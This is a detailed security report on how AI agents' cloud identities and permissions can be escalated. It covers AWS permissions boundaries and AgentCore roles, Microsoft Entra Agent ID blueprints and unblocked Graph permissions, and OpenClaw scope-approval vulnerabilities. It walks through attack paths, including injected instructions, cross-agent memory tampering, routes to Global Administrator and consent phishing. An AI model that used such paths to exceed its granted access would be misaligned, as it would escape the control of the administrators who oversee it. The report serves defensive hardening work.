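AWS introduced permissions boundaries because central security teams couldn't keep up. In AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*, Umair Rehmat describes central teams that had to write every role but lacked the context to do so for hundreds of applications. With boundaries, the central team sets the limits and developers write the roles, without a person having to approve each request. AWS also uses boundaries for companies that request temporary access to a customer's account. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, AWS approves these boundaries beforehand, and they limit any roles the companies create or manage during that access.

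However, no one else checks whether a particular role makes sense. The deployment agent could create fifty functions that can all read every staff profile when only one needs to. If ChartBoundary allowed notifications to outside addresses, the agent could also build a function that emailed the profiles to a stranger. AWS would accept both because every permission falls within the boundary. A boundary therefore limits the damage a hidden instruction can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from following the instruction.

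A boundary also doesn't impose attenuation, so the deployment agent can create a function that reads profiles even though it can't read them itself. In AWS's example, Zhang has no access to S3 but can create a user who does, and AWS concludes that María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3". An administrator approving the deployment agent should likewise read ChartBoundary as a list of things the agent may do. If he accepts the whole list and the agent can't get around the boundary, the agent's reachable authority contains nothing he didn't approve.

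A single boundary broad enough for all kinds of work would be hard to approve. AWS suggests writing several, each suited to a type of application, and letting developers choose among them. This is reasonable for a human developer who needs flexibility. But an agent with the same choice can create a role under each boundary and so reach everything that any of them allows. A narrow boundary therefore limits the agent only if it can't choose a broader one.

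### Execution roles in AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, runs each user session in its own small virtual machine under an IAM role called the execution role. AWS warns in *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that any code inside the machine can obtain that role's credentials. This includes code the model has just written, so an agent that can run code isn't confined to the tools its developer chose. AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

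AWS usually advises customers to put permissions boundaries on the roles that developers create and to restrict the developers themselves by other means. For agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a boundary on every agent's role, so that the limit holds even if somebody changes the role's policy. It lists omitting boundaries as a common mistake, because an agent that can modify IAM policies could then escalate its own privileges. It also recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and carry only the permissions a task requires.

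Another rule in AWS's credentials guide is that an execution role should have "equal or fewer privileges" than the people who can invoke the agent. This applies attenuation to the agent's users and prevents a user from getting access through the agent that they don't have themselves. The rule is awkward for a shared agent, which could then do no more than its least privileged user. AWS also describes passing the user's identity with each request, so that the resource can check what that user may see.

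In April 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore did not follow these principles by default. When a developer deployed an agent, the toolkit could automatically create an execution role with permissions covering resources across the account instead of only the agent's own. Unit 42 named this Agent God Mode.

An intruder who took over one agent could use its role to download another agent's container image, which packages the files the second agent runs from. Unit 42 did this in a test and found the identifier of the second agent's memory store inside the image. The default role allowed any agent to read and alter any memory store whose identifier it knew, so the intruder could copy or falsify the second agent's conversation history. The role also allowed an agent to invoke any other agent in the account.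 Unit 42 published evidence of the download and the recovered identifier, and based the remaining steps on what the role's policy allowed.

The role also gave access to every code interpreter in the account. These tools run code for agents, each under its own role. An agent with few permissions could use a more privileged interpreter's permissions by sending it code. The agent wouldn't need iam:PassRole, and a boundary on newly created roles wouldn't stop it, because somebody else had already attached the role when creating the interpreter. To prevent this, the agent's own permissions would have to exclude interpreters it has no reason to use.

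Unit 42 told AWS about the problem on 17 November 2025 and received clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS said the automatically created roles didn't follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles were for development and testing. By Unit 42's account, AWS's remedy was this warning and advice to write a custom role for each production agent. *AgentCore or AgentSore*, by another security firm, Mitigant, also described the toolkit's role as giving account-wide access to four parts of AgentCore.

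AWS now directs toolkit users to a newer command-line tool, and its *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* gives the same warning about the policies that tool creates. The sample execution roles in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* are narrower than the one Unit 42 examined and don't include access to other agents' memories or code interpreters. However, the sample for agents packaged as containers still allows downloads from every image repository in the account, and such a download was the first step in Unit 42's attack. A developer who copies this sample can restrict that access by naming a single repository.

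The same page contains a riskier example, for administrators who want AWS's web console to create execution roles automatically. It lets the user create roles and policies whose names start with a set prefix, and attach only those policies to those roles. It doesn't restrict what the policies allow. A person or agent with these permissions could write a policy that allowed everything, give it a permitted name and attach it to a new role. The example doesn't require a permissions boundary, although AWS designed boundaries for this situation.

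### Roles that AWS creates by default

In August 2026 AWS (2026) released role manager, which creates roles automatically when somebody sets up a supported service in the web console. For a narrow task, the role gets only the permissions the task needs. AWS can't know in advance what a customer's own code will do, so a new Lambda function gets a role with PowerUserAccess, a ready-made policy that gives broad access to AWS services. AWS says the policy doesn't allow managing IAM, account settings or AWS Organizations, the service that governs groups of accounts.

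That exclusion stops the function from creating a new role for itself. But PowerUserAccess is broad enough that the function might gain permissions beyond it by rewriting the code of another function that runs under a stronger role. AWS advises customers to disable role manager for production workloads and to narrow the roles it has created.

Role manager doesn't let people create roles they couldn't have created by hand. According to AWS's *Manage access to role manager*, AWS checks each underlying action against the user's own permissions and logs the creation of the role. But if a matching role already exists, the user needs only permission to look it up. An administrator who creates a function might therefore leave a powerful role in the account that others can find. They again need iam:PassRole to attach it to their own functions, so an administrator who uses role manager should keep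 its roles off the list of roles that an agent may pass.

Role manager is off by default in most accounts. In accounts opened through AWS's "new experience", it is on, and customers can't turn it off until they activate advanced features, according to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*. Where role manager is on, AgentCore also attaches a role automatically, according to its permissions guide. AgentCore isn't listed in the template directory in AWS's *Overview of role templates*, so a customer should inspect the role in IAM before letting an agent run under it.

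## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: what an agent may hold and who controls it

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an identity system for AI agents that Microsoft made generally available in 2026, does not let agents hold certain roles and permissions, even if an administrator approves them. Microsoft sets these limits itself, whereas customers write AWS permissions boundaries for their own agents. The limits rule out the simplest escalation paths in Microsoft Graph, but an agent can still hold some permissions that lead to Global Administrator, and several kinds of user can take over an agent's identity.

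### Four objects and one credential

An ordinary program in Entra has a registration and a service principal, but Agent ID has more parts. Suppose the company with the chart agent wants a separate agent for each of its five offices. A developer first creates a blueprint, a template that holds the settings all five agents share. The tenant then needs a blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint in the tenant and mainly creates and manages the agents. Each agent gets an agent identity, a special kind of service principal that it uses to sign in to other systems.

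An agent can also have an agent user, an account that behaves much like an employee's. Microsoft recommends creating one only if the agent has to act as a user, for example because it needs a mailbox or works with a service that accepts only user accounts.

The five agents have no passwords of their own because the credentials belong to the blueprint. In a June 2026 study of Agent ID, the security testing firm Compass Security found that it couldn't add a credential to a blueprint principal or an agent identity. An agent working in its own name therefore gets access indirectly.

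1. The agent's harness signs in with the blueprint's credential, which can be a secret, a certificate or a trusted token from another identity system. It asks Entra for an exchange token for one particular agent identity.
2. It presents the exchange token as proof that it may act as that agent identity, and names the service it wants to use, such as Microsoft Graph.
3. Entra issues an access token that carries the agent identity's permissions.

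The sequence differs somewhat when an agent works on behalf of a signed-in user or through an agent user.

A developer who keeps the credential on the blueprint has one credential to manage instead of five. But anyone who obtains it, possibly including one of the agents, can act as all five. If the harness of one chart agent keeps the blueprint's credential where the agent's code can read it, as happens with role credentials on AWS's AgentCore, that agent can sign in as the other four. Microsoft offers a separate helper program, called a sidecar, that obtains tokens for an agent, but the developer still has to make sure the agent can't read the sidecar's credential.

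Agent identities also can't start an interactive consent prompt. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a web page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that trying to do so returns an error, and that someone must authorise an agent's delegated permissions beforehand through its blueprint. The person who consents to an agent's access may therefore do so long before the agent does anything, and may never use it.

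### Why Microsoft treats agents differently

Microsoft explains in its guide to authorisation for agents that many powerful functions in Entra, such as managing users and roles, assume "a human administrator with careful intent". An agent makes its own decisions, can behave unpredictably and works quickly at scale. With an administrator's powers, it might delete users or change security settings without being asked. Microsoft also wants to reduce the risk of an agent escalating its own access.

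An administrator can't make an agent identity a Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator, or add it to a group that can hold directory roles. According to Microsoft's guide, agents can have only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role", but the guide's list of permitted roles had more than 80 entries in June 2026. They included Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator, whose holders run a company's email, documents and chat. Compass highlighted another permitted role, Windows 365 Administrator, because its holders can manage security groups. Robbins had seen attack paths that led through such groups to Global Administrator.

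The June version of the guide also ruled out custom roles, which an organisation defines itself. Microsoft has since dropped that rule, according to three entries in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, but kept the restrictions on privileged administrator roles. A custom role can be narrower than any built-in one, so the change may help a company that wants to give an agent very little access, though it also leaves more to the company's judgement. Some custom roles include the power to consent, so an administrator should check what each role allows before assigning it to an agent.

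Microsoft separately blocks almost 60 Graph permissions for agents. These are some of them.

| What the permission would let an agent do | Blocked permissions |
|---|---|
| Grant permissions or directory roles | AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory |
| Answer consent requests or change consent policies | ConsentRequest.ReadWrite.All, Policy.ReadWrite.PermissionGrant |
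| Create agents or blueprints | AgentIdentity.Create.All, AgentIdentityBlueprint.Create |
| Add credentials to other programs | Application.ReadWrite.All, Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy |
| Reset passwords or change sign-in methods | User-PasswordProfile.ReadWrite.All, UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All |
| Read chats or files across the tenant | Chat.Read.All, Files.Read.All |

Microsoft published this list during the preview. A copy of the page from May 2026, after general release, has the same entries. Microsoft expects the lists of permitted roles and permissions to change.

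Unlike a permission that needs consent, a blocked permission cannot be accepted for an agent by any administrator. Microsoft's authorisation guide gives the example of an agent that draws organisation charts. It may hold User.Read.All to read every profile, but Entra would reject User.ReadWrite.All. Under these rules, the agent in the first section could not have gone from two permissions to 300, because Entra would have refused it the power to grant permissions.

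The list does less to limit what agents can read. It includes permissions for chats, files and calendars but none for mail, so a company can't rely on it to keep agents out of mailboxes.

The blocks also apply only to agents that use Agent ID. If Entra refuses a request, the developer could register the agent as an ordinary program, and a sufficiently senior administrator could then approve any permission for it. Microsoft acknowledges a similar risk when it warns that disabling agent identities across a tenant could push teams towards "less transparent" kinds of identity. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the company began automatically migrating agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building product, to Agent ID in September 2026.

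### What Entra allowed in tests

Under Agent ID, an agent can hold any permission that Microsoft hasn't blocked, whereas an AWS permissions boundary permits only what it lists. Microsoft therefore has to find every dangerous permission, including new ones and those that duplicate an old one under another name.

Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 resources to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six Graph application permissions that Compass classed as dangerous. Those six matter more for assessing risk than the totals, since an agent could hold many ordinary permissions without being able to gain others.

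One of the six, Application.ReadUpdate.All, lets a program modify other programs and add credentials to them. Microsoft blocks Application.ReadWrite.All, whose main danger is the same. Three more, whose names end in AzureADGroup, concern privileged access to groups. The last two are RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory, which a program can use to assign directory roles, and RoleEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.Directory, which concerns who is eligible to activate them. Compass could also give an agent ADSynchronization.ReadWrite.All, a permission on Entra's directory synchronisation service.

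In a test tenant, Compass used RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory to make a user account a Global Administrator. Microsoft blocks the better-known permission for this, RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory. It also bans giving the Global Administrator role to agents, so an agent with RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory can't assign the role to itself, but it can still give it to an account that it or its attacker controls.

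An agent that also held Application.ReadUpdate.All might not need anyone else's account. It could add a credential to an ordinary program, make it a Global Administrator, and then sign in as that program. Compass didn't report trying this combination, so the path is an inference from steps that worked separately.

Compass saw no restrictions on the Azure roles an agent identity could hold. It could even be an Owner, which would let it assign Azure roles to others. Microsoft advises administrators to give an agent an Azure role only on the resource it needs, such as a reader role on a single key vault. Entra doesn't enforce this, so administrators have to limit the roles themselves.

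These results show what Entra would accept in spring 2026, but not how often companies give agents such permissions, each of which an administrator must still grant. Compass spent about two weeks on the research, warned that the product was changing quickly and didn't examine Conditional Access, Entra's rules for allowing and blocking sign-ins. Even so, the tests contradict a general assurance in Microsoft's guide that "tenant-wide write or control isn't allowed for agents". An administrator who relied on that assurance might assume that any permission Entra let them approve was fairly safe.

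Microsoft's list of permitted roles was also incomplete. Compass could assign the Security Reader role to agents even though the list omitted it, and submitted a correction. The June version includes the role.

### Permissions inherited from a blueprint

The company could grant User.Read.All to each of its five chart agents separately, or an administrator could grant it once to the blueprint principal and let the agents inherit it. The blueprint must also mark the permission as inheritable, either by listing it individually or by allowing all permissions from a particular service, such as Graph. If the permission is both granted and inheritable, Entra adds it to the tokens it issues for the agents.

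Suppose the blueprint allows all Graph permissions. Six months later, an administrator gives the blueprint principal permission to read every mailbox, because the agent in the Leeds office must now answer questions about meetings. All five agents receive the permission, although nobody approved the other four to read mail. Their own directory entries have not changed, so a reviewer who looked up the Glasgow agent would find nothing new.

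Compass found that inherited permissions weren't directly visible when it examined an agent identity, for instance through Graph. A reviewer had to combine the blueprint's settings with the permissions of the blueprint principal. The beta version of Graph now includes properties for inherited permissions on the agent identity itself, according to Semperis' *Understanding and Preventing Entra ID Agent Identity Attacks*, which may make this easier. Compass's free assessment tool, EntraFalcon, includes inherited permissions when it ranks agents by risk.

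According to Microsoft's configuration guide, the list of blocked permissions also applies to inheritance. Microsoft also recommends naming individual permissions and starting with the essential ones. With named permissions, the mailbox grant would have reached the chart agents only if somebody had also added it to the blueprint's list. That would have required two decisions, although one person with enough power could make both.

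### A standing power to create agents

Every blueprint principal automatically receives AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager, a permission that lets it create agent identities, up to a documented maximum of 250. Compass found this permission in every token it obtained for a blueprint principal, even when neither the web portal nor Graph showed that anyone had consented to it. Microsoft confirms that the permission is granted automatically and that administrators can't revoke it. They can only disable the blueprint principal or remove it from the tenant.

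Compass's blueprint principal couldn't directly use the other permissions that an administrator had given it, because its tokens contained only permissions for managing agents. It therefore couldn't use the mailbox permission to open any mailboxes itself. But it could create a sixth agent that inherited the permission, and whoever held the blueprint's credential could then sign in as that agent and read every mailbox. In the first section's terms, a blueprint principal holds very few permissions but can reach all those its agents may inherit.

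An ordinary agent identity can't create other agents, because Microsoft blocks agents from holding the permissions needed to do so. This protection fails if the agent can read the blueprint's credential.

Conditional Access is a partial remedy. Microsoft says its rules don't apply when a blueprint obtains a token to create agents, so they can't stop the blueprint from creating the sixth agent. They do apply when that agent requests its own token, so a company that allows only specific agents to sign in would block the sixth one until somebody approved it.

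### Consent phishing across tenants

A company can use a blueprint that belongs to another organisation, for example when it buys an agent from a software vendor. The vendor keeps the blueprint and its credential in its own tenant, while the customer's tenant contains the blueprint principal and the agents. Compass showed how an attacker could abuse this arrangement.

1. The attacker creates a blueprint, lists the permissions it will request and lets its agents inherit any Graph permission.
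2. He sends a consent link to an administrator at another organisation. If the administrator accepts, Entra creates a blueprint principal in the victim's tenant and gives it the requested permissions.
3. He signs in as the blueprint principal, using the credential he controls, and creates an agent identity in the victim's tenant.
4. The new agent inherits the permissions. In Compass's demonstration they included Application.ReadUpdate.All, so the agent could add a credential to one of the victim's own programs and sign in as that program.

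The administrator in this example saw the requested permissions and accepted them. But he accepted them for a blueprint before any of its agents existed, and nobody asked him about the agents created later. Removing one suspicious agent wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could create another until somebody disabled or removed the blueprint principal.

Entra also requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor, a person accountable for the agent's purpose and how long it should exist. In Compass's demonstration, the attacker met this requirement with only the user name of someone in the victim's tenant, and Entra enabled the agent immediately. The listed sponsor may therefore never have heard of the agent.

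Compass advises administrators to check a foreign blueprint's permissions, publisher and business purpose before accepting it, and to grant it high-impact permissions only where there is a clear need and suitable monitoring.

Ordinary employees can also add a blueprint principal to the tenant by accepting a consent page, which Microsoft says they may see when they first sign in to another company's agent. The organisation's consent policies control who may do this. Even if the employee accepts only minor permissions, the blueprint principal has a permanent power to create agents. Those agents could do little at first, but they would inherit any permissions an administrator later added.

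### When an agent asks for more access

Agent ID also lets agents gain access officially through access packages. An administrator creates each package, a set of permissions with rules about who may have it and for how long. An agent can request a package through its own code, or a sponsor can request one for it. Microsoft says packages can contain group memberships, directory roles and API permissions, including Graph's application permissions.

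This can separate duties if the agent requests and somebody else approves. Microsoft also blocks the Graph permission EntitlementManagement.ReadWrite.All for agents, which would otherwise let an agent change the packages. The weak point is the sponsor, who can approve renewals of expiring access according to one version of Microsoft's documentation. The administrators' guide says instead that sponsors can request an extension, which then needs a new approval. A company that wants two people involved should check who approves its packages and choose someone other than the sponsor.

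In April 2026, Microsoft listed as a known problem in the preview that Entra's ordinary procedure for requesting consent didn't work properly for permissions that agents requested. As a workaround, it suggested that users contact an administrator directly.

### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

Microsoft created a directory role, Agent ID Administrator, for people who manage agents. Microsoft's documentation described the role as limited to agent-related objects. But the identity-security vendor Silverfort reported in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) that someone with only this role could take over other service principals in the tenant.

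A user with the role could make themselves an owner of a service principal unrelated to agents. As an owner, they could then add a credential to it and sign in as it. Silverfort demonstrated this by taking over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role.

Silverfort thinks the way Microsoft built the new identities caused the problem. An agent identity is a kind of service principal, and the role included permission to change the owners of agent identities. If Entra checked only that the target was a service principal, and not that it belonged to an agent, the permission would cover every service principal in the tenant. Entra refused when Silverfort tried to make its test user the owner of a program's registration, which fits this explanation because a registration is a different type of object.

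Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. The role can no longer change the owners of service principals unrelated to agents. Entra's documentation listed the role as privileged but its web interface did not, so administrators might have assigned it with less care. Microsoft told Silverfort it would correct the interface.

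About 99% of the customer tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100 such identities. Silverfort sells identity-security products, and its customers may not be typical of organisations that use Entra. The figures show how common the conditions for an attack were, but they don't count the tenants that were actually exposed. Exposure also required someone to hold the role, which Silverfort said few tenants had started to use.

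The flaw gave people who managed agents some of the powers of a tenant administrator, without changing any agent's permissions. An LLM agent couldn't have exploited it directly under its own identity, because Microsoft doesn't let agents hold the Agent ID Administrator role. It could have done so while working on behalf of a user in that role, if its delegated permissions allowed the necessary calls.

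### Who can take over a blueprint

After the fix, Compass ran roughly 460 tests of who could change the objects in Agent ID. It tried six directory roles, the owner and sponsor positions, and a range of Graph permissions. For each, it attempted actions such as adding a credential, adding an owner or granting a permission. Only 60 of the tests succeeded.

That number is fairly low, but several of the successes affected blueprints, which hold the credentials. Blueprint owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could perform every action that Compass tested on a blueprint. A program with the Graph permission AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All could do the same, and one with AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All could add credentials.

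Microsoft's published list shows the first of these permissions as blocked for agents but doesn't include the second. Compass didn't name the second among the dangerous permissions it could assign to an agent, so Entra may block it in practice. An organisation should test this, because an agent that could add credentials to any blueprint could act as any agent in the tenant.

Owners deserve the most attention because they may have no administrator role. Compass demonstrated the risk using a blueprint owner's account. It added a secret to the blueprint, signed in as one of the blueprint's agents, and used that agent's RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory permission to make the owner a Global Administrator. Robbins had used the same method with an ordinary program in 2021.

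When somebody with the Agent ID Developer role creates a blueprint, Microsoft makes that person its owner. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tenant can also have a setting that lets every user create blueprints. Suppose the developer of the chart agents asks for a powerful permission and an administrator approves it after careful review. The administrator has in effect also approved it for the developer, who owns the blueprint and can therefore sign in as the agent and use the permission for any purpose.

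Companies can avoid this by replacing the developer as owner before they grant an agent anything sensitive. Compass recommends that companies protect the owners of powerful agents as carefully as they protect administrators, with strong sign-in requirements and regular reviews.

Sponsors have much less power. In Compass's tests, they could add other sponsors but had no technical control over the agents. However, *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which summarizes a September 2026 change to Microsoft's documentation, says that sponsors can disable an agent identity or recoverably delete it. Only an owner or an administrator can restore it or turn it back on. This division is sensible because a sponsor's mistake can interrupt an agent's work but can't increase its access.

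Compass also found that Application Administrators and Cloud Application Administrators couldn't control objects in Agent ID. However, Microsoft's management guide lists Cloud Application Administrator among the roles that can manage agent identities. Compass didn't test some kinds of management, such as disabling an agent, so both could be true. A company that relies on keeping these administrators away from its agents should test whether they can perform the actions it wants to prevent.

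### An agent as AI Administrator

Microsoft's list of roles that an agent may hold includes AI Administrator, one of the roles that could change everything Compass tested on a blueprint.

The AI Administrator role gained permissions during 2026. In March, Microsoft's *MC1245636* (2026), a notice to customers, announced that AI Administrators could create, change and delete agents, manage the agents' credentials, and consent to most permissions for the whole tenant. By June they could also manage the policies for consent requests, according to *Ai Administrator* (2026), another summary of documentation changes.

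These facts suggest an escalation path. Suppose a company gives the AI Administrator role to an agent that manages its other agents. That agent could add a credential to the blueprint of a more powerful agent, sign in as that agent and use its permissions. If any agent in the tenant holds RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory, the first agent could gain the Global Administrator role this way.

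This is an inference, and neither Microsoft nor Compass reports a test with an agent in the role. Entra might have an additional check that stops agents from changing credentials, whatever role they hold. The role would give an agent much the same power as AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All, which Microsoft blocks agents from holding, evidently because it considers that power too dangerous for them.

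If Robbins was right that service principals can't use the consent route, the role's power to consent is less likely to help an agent. Agents also can't sign in to Entra's web pages, according to Microsoft's April list of known problems. An administrator can avoid both questions by not giving the role to an agent.

The AI Administrator role poses a problem for separation of duties even when only people hold it. Microsoft said that the March changes would remove the need for Global Administrators in routine work and maintain "clear separation of duties". Under those changes, an AI Administrator can't consent to Graph's application permissions, but can create an agent, give it a credential and consent to its other permissions. One person could therefore create an agent that reads mail through Exchange's own interface, which isn't part of Graph, without involving anybody else.

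### How an agent's permissions differ from tenant administration

An agent can have very broad permissions without being able to administer the tenant. The chart agent with User.Read.All can read every profile in the company, but it can't change who may read them. Application.ReadUpdate.All lets an agent take over other programs, so it belongs with administrator powers, even though it sounds more like a maintenance permission. A reviewer therefore needs to ask whether a permission acts on the company's data or on the identities, roles and credentials that control access to it.

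Microsoft requires a sponsor for each new agent identity and blueprint, but the sponsor doesn't choose each action the agent takes. Microsoft noted in April that Entra's audit logs record an agent identity's actions as those of a service principal, so investigators also have to work out whether an agent was involved. They can do this by combining the audit logs with sign-in logs, which do identify agents.

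| | An agent's permissions | Tenant administration |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Data and functions in a service, such as staff profiles, mailboxes or files | The directory itself: identities, roles, credentials and permission grants |
| Reach | With delegated permissions, no more than the signed-in user can reach. With application permissions, up to every item of that kind in the tenant. Some permissions that Entra allows, such as Application.ReadUpdate.All, lead further | Potentially every user and program in the tenant, and any data they can use. Narrower administrator roles cover only part of this |
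| Consent | A user or administrator accepts the permissions, or the agent inherits them from its blueprint without a new prompt. Entra refuses blocked permissions even if an administrator approves | Somebody with power over roles assigns one, and no consent prompt lists what it allows. Some role-holders can then consent on behalf of everyone else |
| Accountability | A sponsor answers for the agent's purpose, and an owner manages it technically. Audit logs show the agent as a service principal | The person who holds the role answers for using it. If a program holds the role, so in effect does anyone who can add a credential to that program |

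## OpenClaw: approvers who could grant more than they held

An agent framework can have its own permission system, separate from the cloud identities its agents use. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal AI agents, lets some users connect new devices and others administer the whole installation. In early 2026, researchers reported several flaws that let someone with limited access become an administrator.

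### The gateway and its scopes

OpenClaw users typically send their agent requests through a chat app such as Telegram, for example to track tasks or fix a bug in a website. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* explains that other programs and devices connect to the system's central program, the gateway, in one of two roles. An operator controls the gateway, for instance from a browser. A node, such as a phone or a second computer, offers functions the agent can use, which may include running programs on that device.

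A new device normally goes through pairing, in which it identifies itself with a cryptographic key and requests a role and scopes. Once somebody approves the request, the gateway issues the device a token with those scopes.

In OpenClaw, a client with the operator.read scope can view the gateway's status, logs and conversations. One with operator.pairing can manage devices, which includes approving requests and replacing tokens. One with operator.admin can change the configuration and approve high-risk actions, and it automatically has every other operator scope. The operator.admin scope is OpenClaw's nearest equivalent to tenant administration. An administrator can also loosen the rules on what a connected node may run, which can lead to control of other computers.

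OpenClaw's documentation now requires attenuation, meaning whoever approves an operator device can grant it only scopes they already hold. The code did not always enforce this.

Suppose a small office shares one gateway. The owner's laptop has operator.admin. A tablet at the front desk has operator.read and operator.pairing, so whoever is on duty can connect colleagues' phones. The tablet should be able to approve a phone that requests read access, but not one that requests administrator access.

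### The five advisories

Each advisory has a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Some scores use version 3.1 and others use version 4.0, and the two versions calculate severity differently.

The earliest flaw let a device choose its own scopes. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, a client that had the gateway's shared password or token could present a new device identity and request the operator.admin scope. The gateway granted it without checking whether the device was paired. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.25 by requiring pairing, with exceptions for some browser connections. According to OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026), a similar flaw affected clients that connected through a trusted proxy without a device identity, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.22.

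The next flaw involved token rotation, in which the gateway replaces a device's token with a new one. An earlier repair, *fix* by coygeek and mbelinky, had limited the new token to scopes that somebody had approved for that device, but the gateway still didn't check the scopes of the caller who requested the rotation.

In the office example, the tablet could request a new token for the owner's laptop with the operator.admin scope. The laptop was approved for that scope, so the request passed and the tablet obtained an administrator's token. The gateway checked only that the requested scopes, Q, were within the set approved for the device, D (Q ⊆ D). In version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw also required them to be within the set the caller holds, C (Q ⊆ C), so the tablet's request fails. *OpenClaw*, the security company Corgea's copy of the advisory, notes that the flaw gave access to the gateway even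 where no nodes were connected. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-32922 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

The same omission affected the approval of new devices. OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026) describes how an approver who held only the operator.pairing scope could approve requests for broader ones. An attacker at the office could have exploited this as follows.

1. He connects a new device and requests operator.admin. The gateway holds the request for approval.
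2. He approves it from the tablet. The gateway checks that the tablet has operator.pairing, which it does, but doesn't compare the requested scope with the tablet's own scopes.
3. The gateway issues the new device an administrator's token.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.22, according to PT Security's *PT-2026-30535* (2026). The code that receives an approval now passes the caller's scopes to the function that carries it out, and that function rejects any requested operator scope the caller lacks.

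In the fourth case, a paired device with read access could reconnect locally using the shared password or token and ask for operator.admin. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35625* (2026) describes how the gateway itself silently approved the wider scopes. From version 2026.3.25, such a request needs explicit approval, according to Averlon's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8*.

The last of the five concerned a chat command for approving devices. OpenClaw had repaired the ordinary approval route in 2026.3.22, but the chat command called the same function without passing the caller's scopes. Anyone with operator.pairing who could use the command could therefore still approve an administrator device. OpenClaw acknowledged in its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), that this "reopened" the earlier escalation, and fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.28.

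| Advisory | Missing check | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-553v-f69r-656j (CVE-2026-32042) | Had anyone paired the device? | 2026.2.25 | 5.3 or 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) |
| CVE-2026-32922 | Did the caller hold the new token's scopes? | 2026.3.11 | 9.4 (CVSS 4.0), 9.9 (CVSS 3.1) |
| CVE-2026-35639 | Did the approver hold the requested scopes? | 2026.3.22 | 8.7 or 9.4 (CVSS 4.0) |
| CVE-2026-35625 | Had anyone approved the wider scopes? | 2026.3.25 | 8.5 (CVSS 4.0), 7.8 (CVSS 3.1) |
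| CVE-2026-33579 | Did the person using the chat command hold the requested scopes? | 2026.3.28 | 9.4 (CVSS 4.0) |

Where a flaw has two scores under the same scoring version, the assessors disagreed about the damage. For the self-assigned scopes, the score in OSV's entry is based on only a limited effect on system integrity. NVD's *CVE-2026-32042* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists a score of 8.7 from the security company VulnCheck, which assumed serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The lower score may reflect OpenClaw's policy of treating anyone with the shared password as a trusted operator. For CVE-2026-35639, the higher score also includes damage to other systems, such as connected nodes.

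In the rotation flaw and both approval flaws, a caller gave out scopes it didn't hold, which attenuation would have prevented. Nobody approved the extra access for the unpaired device or the silent reconnection.

### Why the same fault came back

In *When /pair approve Bypasses the Scope Guard*, Wu Long traces the last flaw to an optional argument in the function that approved devices. The function could check the caller's scopes only if another part of the program supplied them, and it treated the caller as trusted if they were missing. The chat command's developer had checked for operator.pairing and left the rest to the function. Wu Long argues that each choice was reasonable by itself, but together they meant that nothing compared the caller's scopes with those being granted. The fix took eight lines of code.

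OpenClaw's creator gave much the same explanation in *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. He attributed the flaw to an incomplete fix and said that the function "failed open" when it didn't receive the caller's scopes. In *Here's why it's prudent for OpenClaw users to assume compromise*, the technology journalist Goodin (2026) wrote that the function didn't check the approver's permissions. That was true of the chat command, but by then the function did check them for approvals made through the ordinary route.

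OpenClaw kept having to fix related flaws. Version 2026.3.28 also added the missing check to the approval of nodes, which had its own code, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026). Two weaknesses remained in the handling of existing devices:

- Token rotation could still produce a token for a role that nobody had approved, until version 2026.4.8. OSV's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) gives this a score of 7.7 in CVSS 4.0.
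- A device that was pairing again could send an empty list of scopes and skip the check, which might let it keep or recover broader access than the approver could grant. OpenClaw fixed this in 2026.4.25, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53852* (2026) scores it only 2.3 in CVSS 4.0.

With both the empty list and the chat command's missing argument, the gateway treated the absence of information as a reason to allow the request. OpenClaw currently lets a repair request without explicit scopes inherit those of the device's existing token, but if that token has operator.admin, the approver must have it too.

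GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) reports another flaw in the chat command, which let people who could send the agent commands but had no pairing scope create setup codes for new devices. They could use a code to add a device with operator access, and it kept its credentials until somebody removed it. Exploiting this flaw didn't require a pending request or an approver. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.4. Corgea also describes a flaw similar to the silent reconnection, in which a caller on some local networks could fake its location and get a lasting administrator token.

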